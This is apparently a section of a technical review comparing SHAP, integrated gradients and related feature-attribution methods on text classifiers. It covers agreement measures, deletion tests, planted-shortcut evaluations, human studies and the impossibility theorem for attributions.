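In their 2023 study, Kamp and colleagues varied $k$ using the same task and the same six methods. The pairs of methods fell into three groups by level of agreement. Partition SHAP and LIME agreed most, especially at small $k$. Every pair that included the average gradient or the gradient multiplied by the input was in the lowest group. The remaining pairs, including Partition SHAP with full IG, were in the middle. Agreement in the middle and lowest groups rose with $k$, as one would expect from chance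 alone.

Krishna and colleagues published an influential study of disagreement between explanation methods in 2022. According to Kamp and colleagues, it found consistent disagreement, with more agreement among gradient-based methods than among methods that mask or alter words. Kamp and colleagues found the opposite on e-SNLI. For text, Krishna and colleagues set $k$ to 11, a quarter of the average length of their texts. On a text of 15 words, two selections of 11 must share at least seven words, and random selections share 73% of their words on average. The two studies also used different data and models, so the cut-off is only one possible reason for their opposite results.

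Dynamic k is meant to remove the arbitrary choice of $k$, and it does adapt to the length of the text. On spans, it raised agreement by up to 0.07 over a fixed $k$ of 4, with the largest rise between the average gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input. But for these two methods, it also raised the number of selected spans per text from between three and four to between six and seven, out of about 15. The same increase would raise agreement between random selections by about 0.07, so there is little sign that dynamic k improved agreement beyond the effect of selecting more spans.

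The rule has another drawback for negation. Two neighbouring tokens can't both score higher than their neighbours, so dynamic k can never select both "not" and "worth" in "not worth watching". This makes the selections less repetitive when neighbouring words carry the same signal, but it leaves out one of the words when both matter.

A more informative report would give the overlap at several values of $k$, alongside the overlap for shuffled scores. Both use the same attributions, so the classifier doesn't need to run again.

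### Fact-checking and content moderation

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, a bachelor's thesis (Simons, 2023), is one of the few sources that directly compare KernelSHAP and IG rankings. It uses a BERT-based model that checks claims against Wikipedia passages. The mean tau between the two rankings was 0.02 on 100 test examples and 0.01 on 100 training examples, and neither was significantly different from zero.

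This is weak evidence about the formulas. KernelSHAP used only 300 samples per text, although the model accepts up to 512 tokens, so the regression could have more unknowns than measurements. Simons suggests that 300 samples may have been too few, but a single text already took about half an hour. The tau between KernelSHAP and LIME was only 0.05 on the test examples, even though both mask words. IG also explained only the second half of the model, which receives text that the first half has already filtered.

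Two comparisons from 2026 describe differences without measuring agreement. For *Beyond Accuracy* (March 2026), Dhara and Sheth trained RoBERTa to detect toxic comments on news sites and inspected explanations of correct and incorrect predictions. They report that SHAP concentrated its scores on a few explicit words, such as insults, while IG spread its scores over more of the comment. They see this as a trade-off because SHAP is easier to read but IG includes more context.

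The printed examples can't support that comparison because they come from different comments. The SHAP example is a toxic comment containing the word "moron". The IG example is a comment that the model classifies as non-toxic with 99.7% probability, and its highest scores go to "away", "war" and "to". A harmless comment may have no single word on which any method could concentrate its scores. A fair test would show both explanations for the same comments, with the share of the total that falls on the top few words.

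Concentration also differs from ranking. If one method gives three words scores of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 and another gives them 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, the first method's scores are more concentrated, but tau and top-k overlap are both perfect because the order is the same. Dhara and Sheth's finding could therefore be true even if the two methods ranked the words identically.

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, April 2026) compared IG, KernelSHAP and attention on DistilBERT with SST-2. Kancharla's impression was that IG clearly highlighted sentiment words, while SHAP looked noisy and changed between runs, which is nearly the reverse of Dhara and Sheth's impression. The paper gives no figures for this variation or for agreement between the methods. Some of the contrast between IG and SHAP is expected, since only KernelSHAP uses random sampling.

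The two papers usefully describe what analysts see with common software. They report opposite impressions of SHAP, which suggests that its settings affect how clear an explanation looks, though a difference between the tasks could also explain the disagreement.

### When agreement rises or falls

The numerical results come from BiLSTMs and relatives of BERT, all of them much smaller than current language models. Even for these models, researchers have tested only some of the conditions that could affect agreement:

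| Condition | Effect on agreement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger $k$ | Rises, at least partly by chance | Tested by Kamp and colleagues in 2023 |
| Longer text with fixed $k$ | Falls, as chance overlap does | Tested in 2023 for the methods as a group |
| Longer text, measured by tau | No consistent direction between SST-2 and IMDb | Neely and colleagues did not isolate length |
| DistilBERT instead of a BiLSTM | Falls | Tested by Neely and colleagues |
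| Pairs of texts instead of single texts | Falls for the BiLSTM, not for DistilBERT | Tested by Neely and colleagues |
| Spans instead of tokens | Rises, but hardly relative to chance | Tested by Kamp and colleagues in 2024 |
| Phrases as players | Unknown | Not tested in these studies |
| The same filler for both methods | Should rise | Not isolated in these studies |
| More samples for Shapley values | Should rise | Not tested for agreement with IG |

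The choice of model has a large effect on agreement, but the cause is unclear. Attention and layer normalisation make the score change nonlinearly between the baseline and the text, so the two formulas give different results. DistilBERT also differs from the BiLSTM in its pretraining, its tokenizer and probably in how accurately a given number of steps approximates the integral.

The ferret package starts IG from padding, while Partition SHAP normally fills gaps with [MASK], so the figures of Kamp and colleagues reflect differences in both formula and filler. Running IG from [MASK] on the same texts would be an easy way to separate the two effects.

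The two methods may not fully agree even when their scores are exact and use the same filler. For "not worth watching", the Shapley values are −4, 0 and 0, and the IG scores are −3.5, −1 and +0.5. Tau-b is 0.82, and both methods give "not" the largest score in absolute value, but it is the only word whose sign they agree on.

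## Testing which ranking reflects the model

Integrated gradients (IG) ranks "worth" above "watching" as a contributor to the negative classification of "not worth watching", but the two words have equal Shapley values. There is no known correct ranking to check these against, because the words' influence on the network is the unknown that attributions are meant to reveal. Researchers therefore test rankings indirectly by removing the top-ranked words, planting a clue that they know the model uses, comparing explanations of retrained models, or asking people which words matter.

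### Removing the top words

Deletion tests assume that removing an important word should change the score a lot. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, describe the two most widely used measures. For a text $x$ of $L$ words and a score $f$ for the predicted class, comprehensiveness $\kappa$ and sufficiency $\sigma$ are

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[f(x) - f(x_{-l})\right], \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[f(x) - f(x_{+l})\right]$$

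Here $x_{-l}$ is the text without its $l$ top-ranked words, and $x_{+l}$ contains only those words. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Both measures depend only on how the words are ranked, not on the size of their scores.

For the negative class of "not worth watching", with logits as scores, IG ranks the words in the order "not", "worth", "watching". This order has a comprehensiveness of 4.25 and a sufficiency of 2.25. Swapping the last two words raises both measures by 0.25, which improves comprehensiveness and worsens sufficiency by the same amount. The test therefore can't determine whether "worth" or "watching" should rank higher, which is the only point on which the two methods disagree.

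On real text the scores do differ. Zhou and Shah explained a RoBERTa classifier on film reviews from SST, with an average length of 19 words, and deleted words outright:

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference | Verdicts that flip without the top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 | 23.0% |
| IG | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 | 16.9% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 | 25.5% |
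| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 | 26.4% |
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 | 25.0% |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 | 3.4% |

SHAP beats IG in every column, partly because SHAP and the test both run the model on texts with missing words. IG never does this, and its path here started from zero vectors, whereas the test deleted words. The test's bias toward methods that remove words is clearest with leave-one-out, which comes first in the last column because it ranks words by the effect of deleting them one at a time.

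Zhou and Shah's main point is that anyone can optimise these measures directly. A 19-word review has about $10^{17}$ possible rankings, too many to try, so they use a beam search:

- Try each word in first place and keep the 100 partial rankings with the best difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency so far.
- Extend each of these by every remaining word and again keep the best 100.
- Continue until every word has a rank, then choose the best complete ranking.

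The search took 4.37 seconds per text, slightly less than LIME. Keeping only one partial ranking cut the time to 0.38 seconds and still reached a difference of 0.697. Zhou and Shah suspected the search might exploit quirks of the two measures, but its rankings also did well on most other deletion measures and stayed ahead when random noise reordered the words.

They conclude that someone who accepts comprehensiveness and sufficiency as the definition of quality has no reason to use SHAP or IG. They are right, but this also limits what a high score on those metrics can prove. The search finds an order of removing words that does well on the metrics, but it doesn't divide the model's score among the words or show how much more one word matters than the next.

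A fairer comparison would use one filler throughout. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) used the [UNK] token as IG's baseline, as KernelSHAP's filler and as the replacement in the test. They replaced words in order of importance until the predicted class changed, and recorded the share of words replaced. SHAP needed fewer words than IG in all 16 combinations of four datasets and four BERT-family models. For BERT on IMDB reviews, SHAP needed 10% of the words, IG 39% and a random order 58%.

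Even with the shared filler, SHAP has an advantage because its scores have signs. IG's ranking uses the length of each token's attribution vector, which has no sign, so a word that counts against the prediction can rank as high as one that supports it. A signed version of IG did worse than a random order in 13 of the 16 cases, which is poor enough to suggest a fault in the calculation. The software's IG scores may already have been multiplied by the difference between input and baseline, and the signed version may then have multiplied them by the word's embedding as well.

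Zafar, Donini and colleagues also ran the deletion test on classifiers with untrained final layers. On SST-2 with BERT, the class changed after 26% of the words were deleted in SHAP's order, against 49% in a random order. A faithful method should find the words that sway an untrained classifier too, so the result is better read as a warning about the measure than as a failure, which is how they count it. A good deletion score doesn't show that the model has learned anything sensible, or that the explanation would reveal it if the model hadn't.

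### Planting a clue

Another approach is to create a model whose reasons are partly known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, trained classifiers to rely on a shortcut, a simple rule that predicts the label from a few tokens. They used this procedure:

- Invent tokens that don't occur in the data and a rule that links them to the label.
- Insert the tokens at random places in copies of real texts, relabel these copies according to the rule, and add them to the training data, which grows by 20%.
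- Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
- Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The first model should be right almost always and the second only half of the time.
- Check how many of the planted tokens an attribution method ranks at the top.

The models passed the check with at least 99.7% accuracy on shortcut texts, compared with 50% for models trained without the shortcut. Each shortcut followed one of three rules: a single token determined the label, a token counted only if a second one was also present, or the order of two tokens determined the label. Applying each rule to three datasets (SST-2, IMDB and comments labelled for toxicity) gave nine tests for BERT and nine for an LSTM.

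Bastings and colleagues describe eight settings for integrated gradients. It can explain logits or probabilities, start from zero vectors or from a special token ([MASK] for BERT, [UNK] for the LSTM), and use 100 or 1,000 steps. Averaging their published precision over the nine tests gives:

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| IG, logits, zero vectors | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| IG, logits, special token | 0.84 | 0.65 |
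| IG, probabilities, zero vectors | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| IG, probabilities, special token | 0.80 | 0.43 with 100 steps, 0.46 with 1,000 |
| Length of the plain gradient | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| LIME, [UNK], 3,000 masked texts | 0.85 | 0.83 |

For the LSTM, all the IG settings do fairly well and easily beat the plain gradient. For BERT, the plain gradient does better than IG, and even the best IG setting finds only about two thirds of the planted tokens. The number of steps hardly matters, but changing the baseline from zero vectors to [MASK] raises IG's average from 0.44 to 0.65. A [PAD] baseline does worse than zero vectors on BERT, with an average of 0.36 for logits.

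The zero-vector rows for BERT are suspicious because in each of the nine tests their precision equals, to two decimals, that of a single gradient multiplied by the input. Bastings and colleagues infer that extra steps make no difference, but a network this nonlinear should produce at least small differences, especially between logits and probabilities. The agreement may come from the software or layer normalisation, so these rows are weak evidence against IG in general.

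The study doesn't include a Shapley method. Zhou and Shah's planted-word test does, and it compares SHAP directly with IG. They gave reviews random labels and then made part of the text predict the label. They either added a word such as "awful" or "brilliant", added a short sentence, or replaced common words, for example turning every article into "a" for one class and "the" for the other. In half of the tests, they changed the texts of only one class. Precision is the share of planted words that a method ranks at the top:

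| Planted clue | SHAP | IG | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word, both classes | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| One word, one class | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Sentence, both classes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Sentence, one class | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Replaced words, both classes | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Replaced words, one class | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

SHAP does better throughout, and its lead is clearest on single words. IG again used zero vectors as its baseline, which did badly on BERT in the other study, so a different baseline might narrow the gap.

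The results for sentences are harder to interpret, because the researchers know which sentence the model relies on but not which words in it. When only one class contained a planted sentence, SHAP ranked the sentence's lowest word 98% of the way down the list on average, compared with 55% for IG. But a model can recognise "Surely recommend it!" from a single word and ignore the other two. SHAP's low ranking of those two words may then be correct, even though it counts as a mistake in the test.

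Tests with a single planted token avoid this problem, but they are too easy to distinguish the two formulas. If a model's score depended only on whether one token was present, the dummy axiom would give every other word a score of zero under both exact Shapley values and IG. A failure therefore suggests a problem with the settings, numerical error, or a model that also uses other words. We learn little from it about how a method would divide a joint effect such as the −6 in "not worth watching".

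### Retrained and untrained models

Zafar, Donini and colleagues also tested whether explanations stay the same when they should. They trained each classifier twice from different random starting values and compared the words that the two copies ranked in the top quarter. To test whether explanations change when they should, they compared a trained classifier with one whose final layers had random weights. In both tests, the layers below the final ones started from the same pretrained encoder.

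They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of words that both selections contain divided by the number that at least one contains. Two random selections of a quarter of the words have an index of about 14%. The averages over the 16 combinations of dataset and model were:

| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |
| IG | 56% | 50% |
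| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |

The two trained models gave the same class for 88% to 98% of the texts, and the comparison used only those texts. SHAP clearly separates trained from untrained models, IG hardly does, and the plain gradient does not. This favours SHAP, though the IG scores were again vector lengths without signs. Such lengths may depend heavily on the shared encoder, which was not randomised.

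The comparison between trained models is less informative. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", one model may rely on "dull" and the other on "boring", and both will classify the review as negative. Faithful explanations of the two models should then differ. A method that ranked words by length would give identical explanations for both models while ignoring how they work. Sampling noise can also lower the overlap between SHAP's explanations even when the models don't differ.

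### Sentences against tokens

The follow-up study, *More Than Words*, repeated both comparisons with sentences instead of tokens. Zafar and colleagues used IMDB reviews (about 10 sentences each), medical abstracts (8 sentences) and Wikipedia articles with a neutral or promotional tone (117 sentences). With four models per dataset, there were 12 combinations. For SHAP, they scored sentences both as players and as sums of token scores, while for IG they summed token scores:

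| Combinations in which | SHAP, sentences as players | SHAP, summed tokens | IG, summed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| two trained models agreed more on sentences than on tokens | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| a trained and an untrained model agreed less on sentences than on tokens | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that using sentences as players makes SHAP more robust on both tests but makes IG more robust on only one. With sentences as players, all four exceptions to the first row came from Wikipedia, the dataset with by far the longest texts.

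Their most striking figures come from BERT on IMDB. With sentences as players, two trained models ranked exactly the same sentences in the top quarter in 53% of the reviews, which never happened with tokens. The trained and untrained models had no top sentences in common in 49% of the reviews, compared with 8% when the players were tokens.

These percentages partly reflect how few sentences each review has. The top quarter of a ten-sentence review is two or three sentences. Two random selections of two sentences have nothing in common 62% of the time, and two random selections of three have nothing in common 29% of the time, so 49% is about what chance would give. For tokens, the earlier study found an average overlap of 15% between trained and untrained BERT on the same dataset, also at chance level. SHAP therefore passes this test for both sentences and tokens. The agreement between the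 two trained models is more convincing, because random selections would be identical in at most 2% of the reviews.

IG may have done poorly because its sentence scores add up unsigned token scores. Its token results in a deletion test closely match those of the unsigned version in the earlier study, which suggests that the scores here were unsigned too. Adding them up would rank long sentences highest whatever the model has learned, so a trained and an untrained model would agree on which sentences rank highest.

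Treating sentences as players also made SHAP's explanations more repeatable between runs. With summed token scores, the median overlap between runs ranged from 17 percentage points lower than for tokens to 13 points higher.

The two phrase scores have rarely been compared on real classifiers, but Zafar and colleagues did so with the same deletion test, removing whole sentences in order of importance until the predicted class changed. On IMDB with BERT, they had to remove 61% of the text when the sentences were players, 68% with summed SHAP scores and 78% with IG. Scoring sentences as players did better than summing SHAP scores in all 12 combinations. The comparison favours sentence players, though, because their scores contain less sampling noise and are calculated by removing whole sentences, as the test does.

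With tokens, the same test required deleting 15% of the text for SHAP and 39% for IG on IMDB. On the medical abstracts, the figures were 25% and 26%. SHAP's lead in deletion tests therefore depends on the dataset.

### A test with human readers

In the last part of the study, people recruited online classified 50 reviews or 50 Wikipedia articles. Some saw no highlights, some saw highlighted words, and some saw highlighted sentences. The highlights covered a tenth of the text and came from explanations of a BERT model.

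| Highlights | Accuracy, reviews | Time for 50 reviews | Accuracy, Wikipedia | Time for 50 articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 2,111 s | 0.62 | 2,292 s |
| Words | 0.80 | 2,084 s | 0.61 | 3,134 s |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 2,104 s | 0.65 | 2,047 s |

Highlights made people less accurate on the reviews, which were easy to judge without help. On the Wikipedia text, readers who saw highlighted sentences were the fastest and most accurate.

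Zafar and colleagues call sentences significantly better than words, but their tests don't support this for accuracy. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they required a p-value below 0.017, and the comparison between sentences and words gave 0.03 for the reviews and 0.10 for Wikipedia. Even these p-values are probably too low, because each group had only 12 to 15 people and the calculation treats one person's 50 answers as if they came from 50 people.

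The participants also had to identify the true label rather than the model's prediction. An explanation can help with this by highlighting an informative sentence that the model barely used. Sentence explanations did better than word explanations with human readers but worse in the deletion test, which Zafar and colleagues describe as a possible misalignment between the two kinds of measure.

### Words that people would mark

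An easier way to compare explanations with human judgment is to use datasets in which annotators have marked the words that justify a label. This measures plausibility, or how convincing an explanation looks. In the 2017 question classifier, IG attributed a yes/no prediction to the name "charles". No annotator would mark that word, so a method that correctly reported the model's reliance on it would score lower.

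In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) measured plausibility and faithfulness separately. They explained the predictions of BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network on film reviews, tweets and sentence pairs. For plausibility, they compared the rankings with the words annotators had marked. For faithfulness, they masked from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10% and tracked how the model's performance fell. High scores on one measure did not reliably come with high scores on the other.

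Their comparison includes sampled Shapley values but not IG, so it can't show which of the two is better, even though it generally favours "gradient-based" methods. The gradient methods it covers use a single gradient at the input. The best of them multiplies the gradient by the input and takes the length of the resulting vector.

Shapley sampling did well at indicating the model's confidence, as expected, since its scores come from changes in that confidence. Its overall results were weaker, and on film reviews with BERT it averaged 0.481 across all the study's measures, below the 0.517 for random scores. These reviews averaged 835 tokens, and a fixed number of sampled orders leaves a lot of noise in the scores for texts that long, so the result is evidence more about the estimator than about exact Shapley values.

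### When methods agree

Kamp and colleagues give a token a higher relevance score the more methods select it. This score measures agreement between methods, which may not reflect how much the token matters to the model. Agreement is therefore not necessarily a substitute if no test is decisive.

That reading would need methods with independent errors. SHAP and LIME both score masked texts, so an unfamiliar filler can distort both sets of scores in the same way. IG and the plain gradient are both computed from the model's gradients. Adding three more gradient methods to a comparison would make the words that gradients tend to select look more relevant, without adding new evidence about the model.

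Agreement between methods is still useful for checking a single claim. In "not worth watching", Shapley values, IG and leave-one-out all rank "not" first, although they use different coalitions or slopes. An analyst can report that result with more confidence than the order of "worth" and "watching". But all three methods use the same filler and the same network, so the model's response to the filler could be distorting all three sets of scores.

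According to Sarpong and Commey, disagreement between methods is informative only if the methods share a value function, baseline, path and distribution of altered inputs. They sensibly recommend checking first that both methods explain the same output and use the same units. Shapley values and IG can never meet the whole condition, because they differ in the paths they use. But once the output, units and filler are the same and numerical error is small, a remaining gap is still informative, because it shows that the score does not change linearly between the fillers and the words.

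### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether any method that satisfies the usual axioms could answer a user's questions about a model. These questions are about small changes to an input, such as whether raising it would raise the score, or whether the score responds to it at all.

The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem also assumes that the baseline can lie outside the range of changes the user cares about, and that the class of possible models includes certain piecewise linear functions, as the class of ordinary neural networks does.

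Suppose two networks each take one input, and both scores start at 0 at the filler and end at +2 at the word. The first network's score rises in a straight line, while the second's rises to +3 halfway and then falls. Completeness forces an attribution of +2 in both cases, so the attribution doesn't show that, near the word, moving further from the filler raises the first score and lowers the second.

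Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any behaviour near the input and any number, some model in the class has both that behaviour and that number as its attribution. If a user decides between two behaviours by applying a fixed rule to the attribution, the rule's worst-case success rates for the two behaviours add up to at most 100%, which a coin toss also achieves.

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, since the worst case may not be typical. For a simple family of one-variable polynomials with random coefficients, the attribution had the wrong sign for the local slope between 25% and 50% of the time. In experiments with networks trained on tables and images, SHAP and IG performed close to random guessing. The plain gradient and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images every method performed at about chance level. None of these experiments used text.

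For words, the theorem's consequences depend on the question. Text can't contain "worth" at 95% strength, so questions about tiny changes have little practical meaning. Replacing "strong" with "stable" is a realistic change, and according to the paper that proves the theorem, the proof extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. An attribution that compares "strong" with a filler therefore gives no guarantee about the effect of switching to "stable". If a position can hold only its original word or the filler, the theorem doesn't apply, because the filler is the only alternative to ask about.

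A Shapley value is a correct average of marginal contributions whatever the theorem implies, so Sarpong and Commey are too broad when they summarise the theorem as showing that no method can combine linearity, completeness and a criterion of faithfulness. It is a mistake, though, to use a Shapley value to answer a different question, such as how the output would change if a word were replaced. For such questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed inputs, which takes one extra run for a single replaced word.

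### Language models and learned rankings

The word-level results above come from studies published between 2020 and 2022, on BERT, related models and smaller networks. More recent work applies similar tests to larger models, but often scores units other than single words. The 2025 tests of SPEX measured how well a set of interaction terms predicted a language model's outputs on masked texts. The result depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

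*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) ranks the internal parts, such as attention heads, of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The method learns the ranking by optimising the task directly. At each training step, it draws a random number $k$ and leaves roughly the $k$ highest-scoring parts unchanged. It shifts the others towards the values they would have for a contrasting prompt, then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of simple training, the expected scores match those from a version of IG with the average score subtracted.

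They present this as a way around the impossibility theorem. The method learns a ranking instead of shares that must add up, and it optimises for what the user wants to know, as Bilodeau and colleagues suggested. The baselines include IG but no Shapley method.

On the public leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the method scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score divides the model's preference for one answer over another when only the top-ranked parts remain by the complete model's preference, averaged over selections of different sizes. Selections that reproduced the model perfectly at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that keeping only the selected parts produces, on average, a much stronger preference for the answer than the complete model has.

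Arora and colleagues point out this flaw themselves, and add that even a random ranking scores about 0.25. They therefore also report how often the reduced model still gives the original answer, with more weight on small selections. Their method does well on that measure too. But the leaderboard result has the same problem as deletion tests for words, because once a method optimises the score directly, a higher score can mean a less accurate picture of the model.
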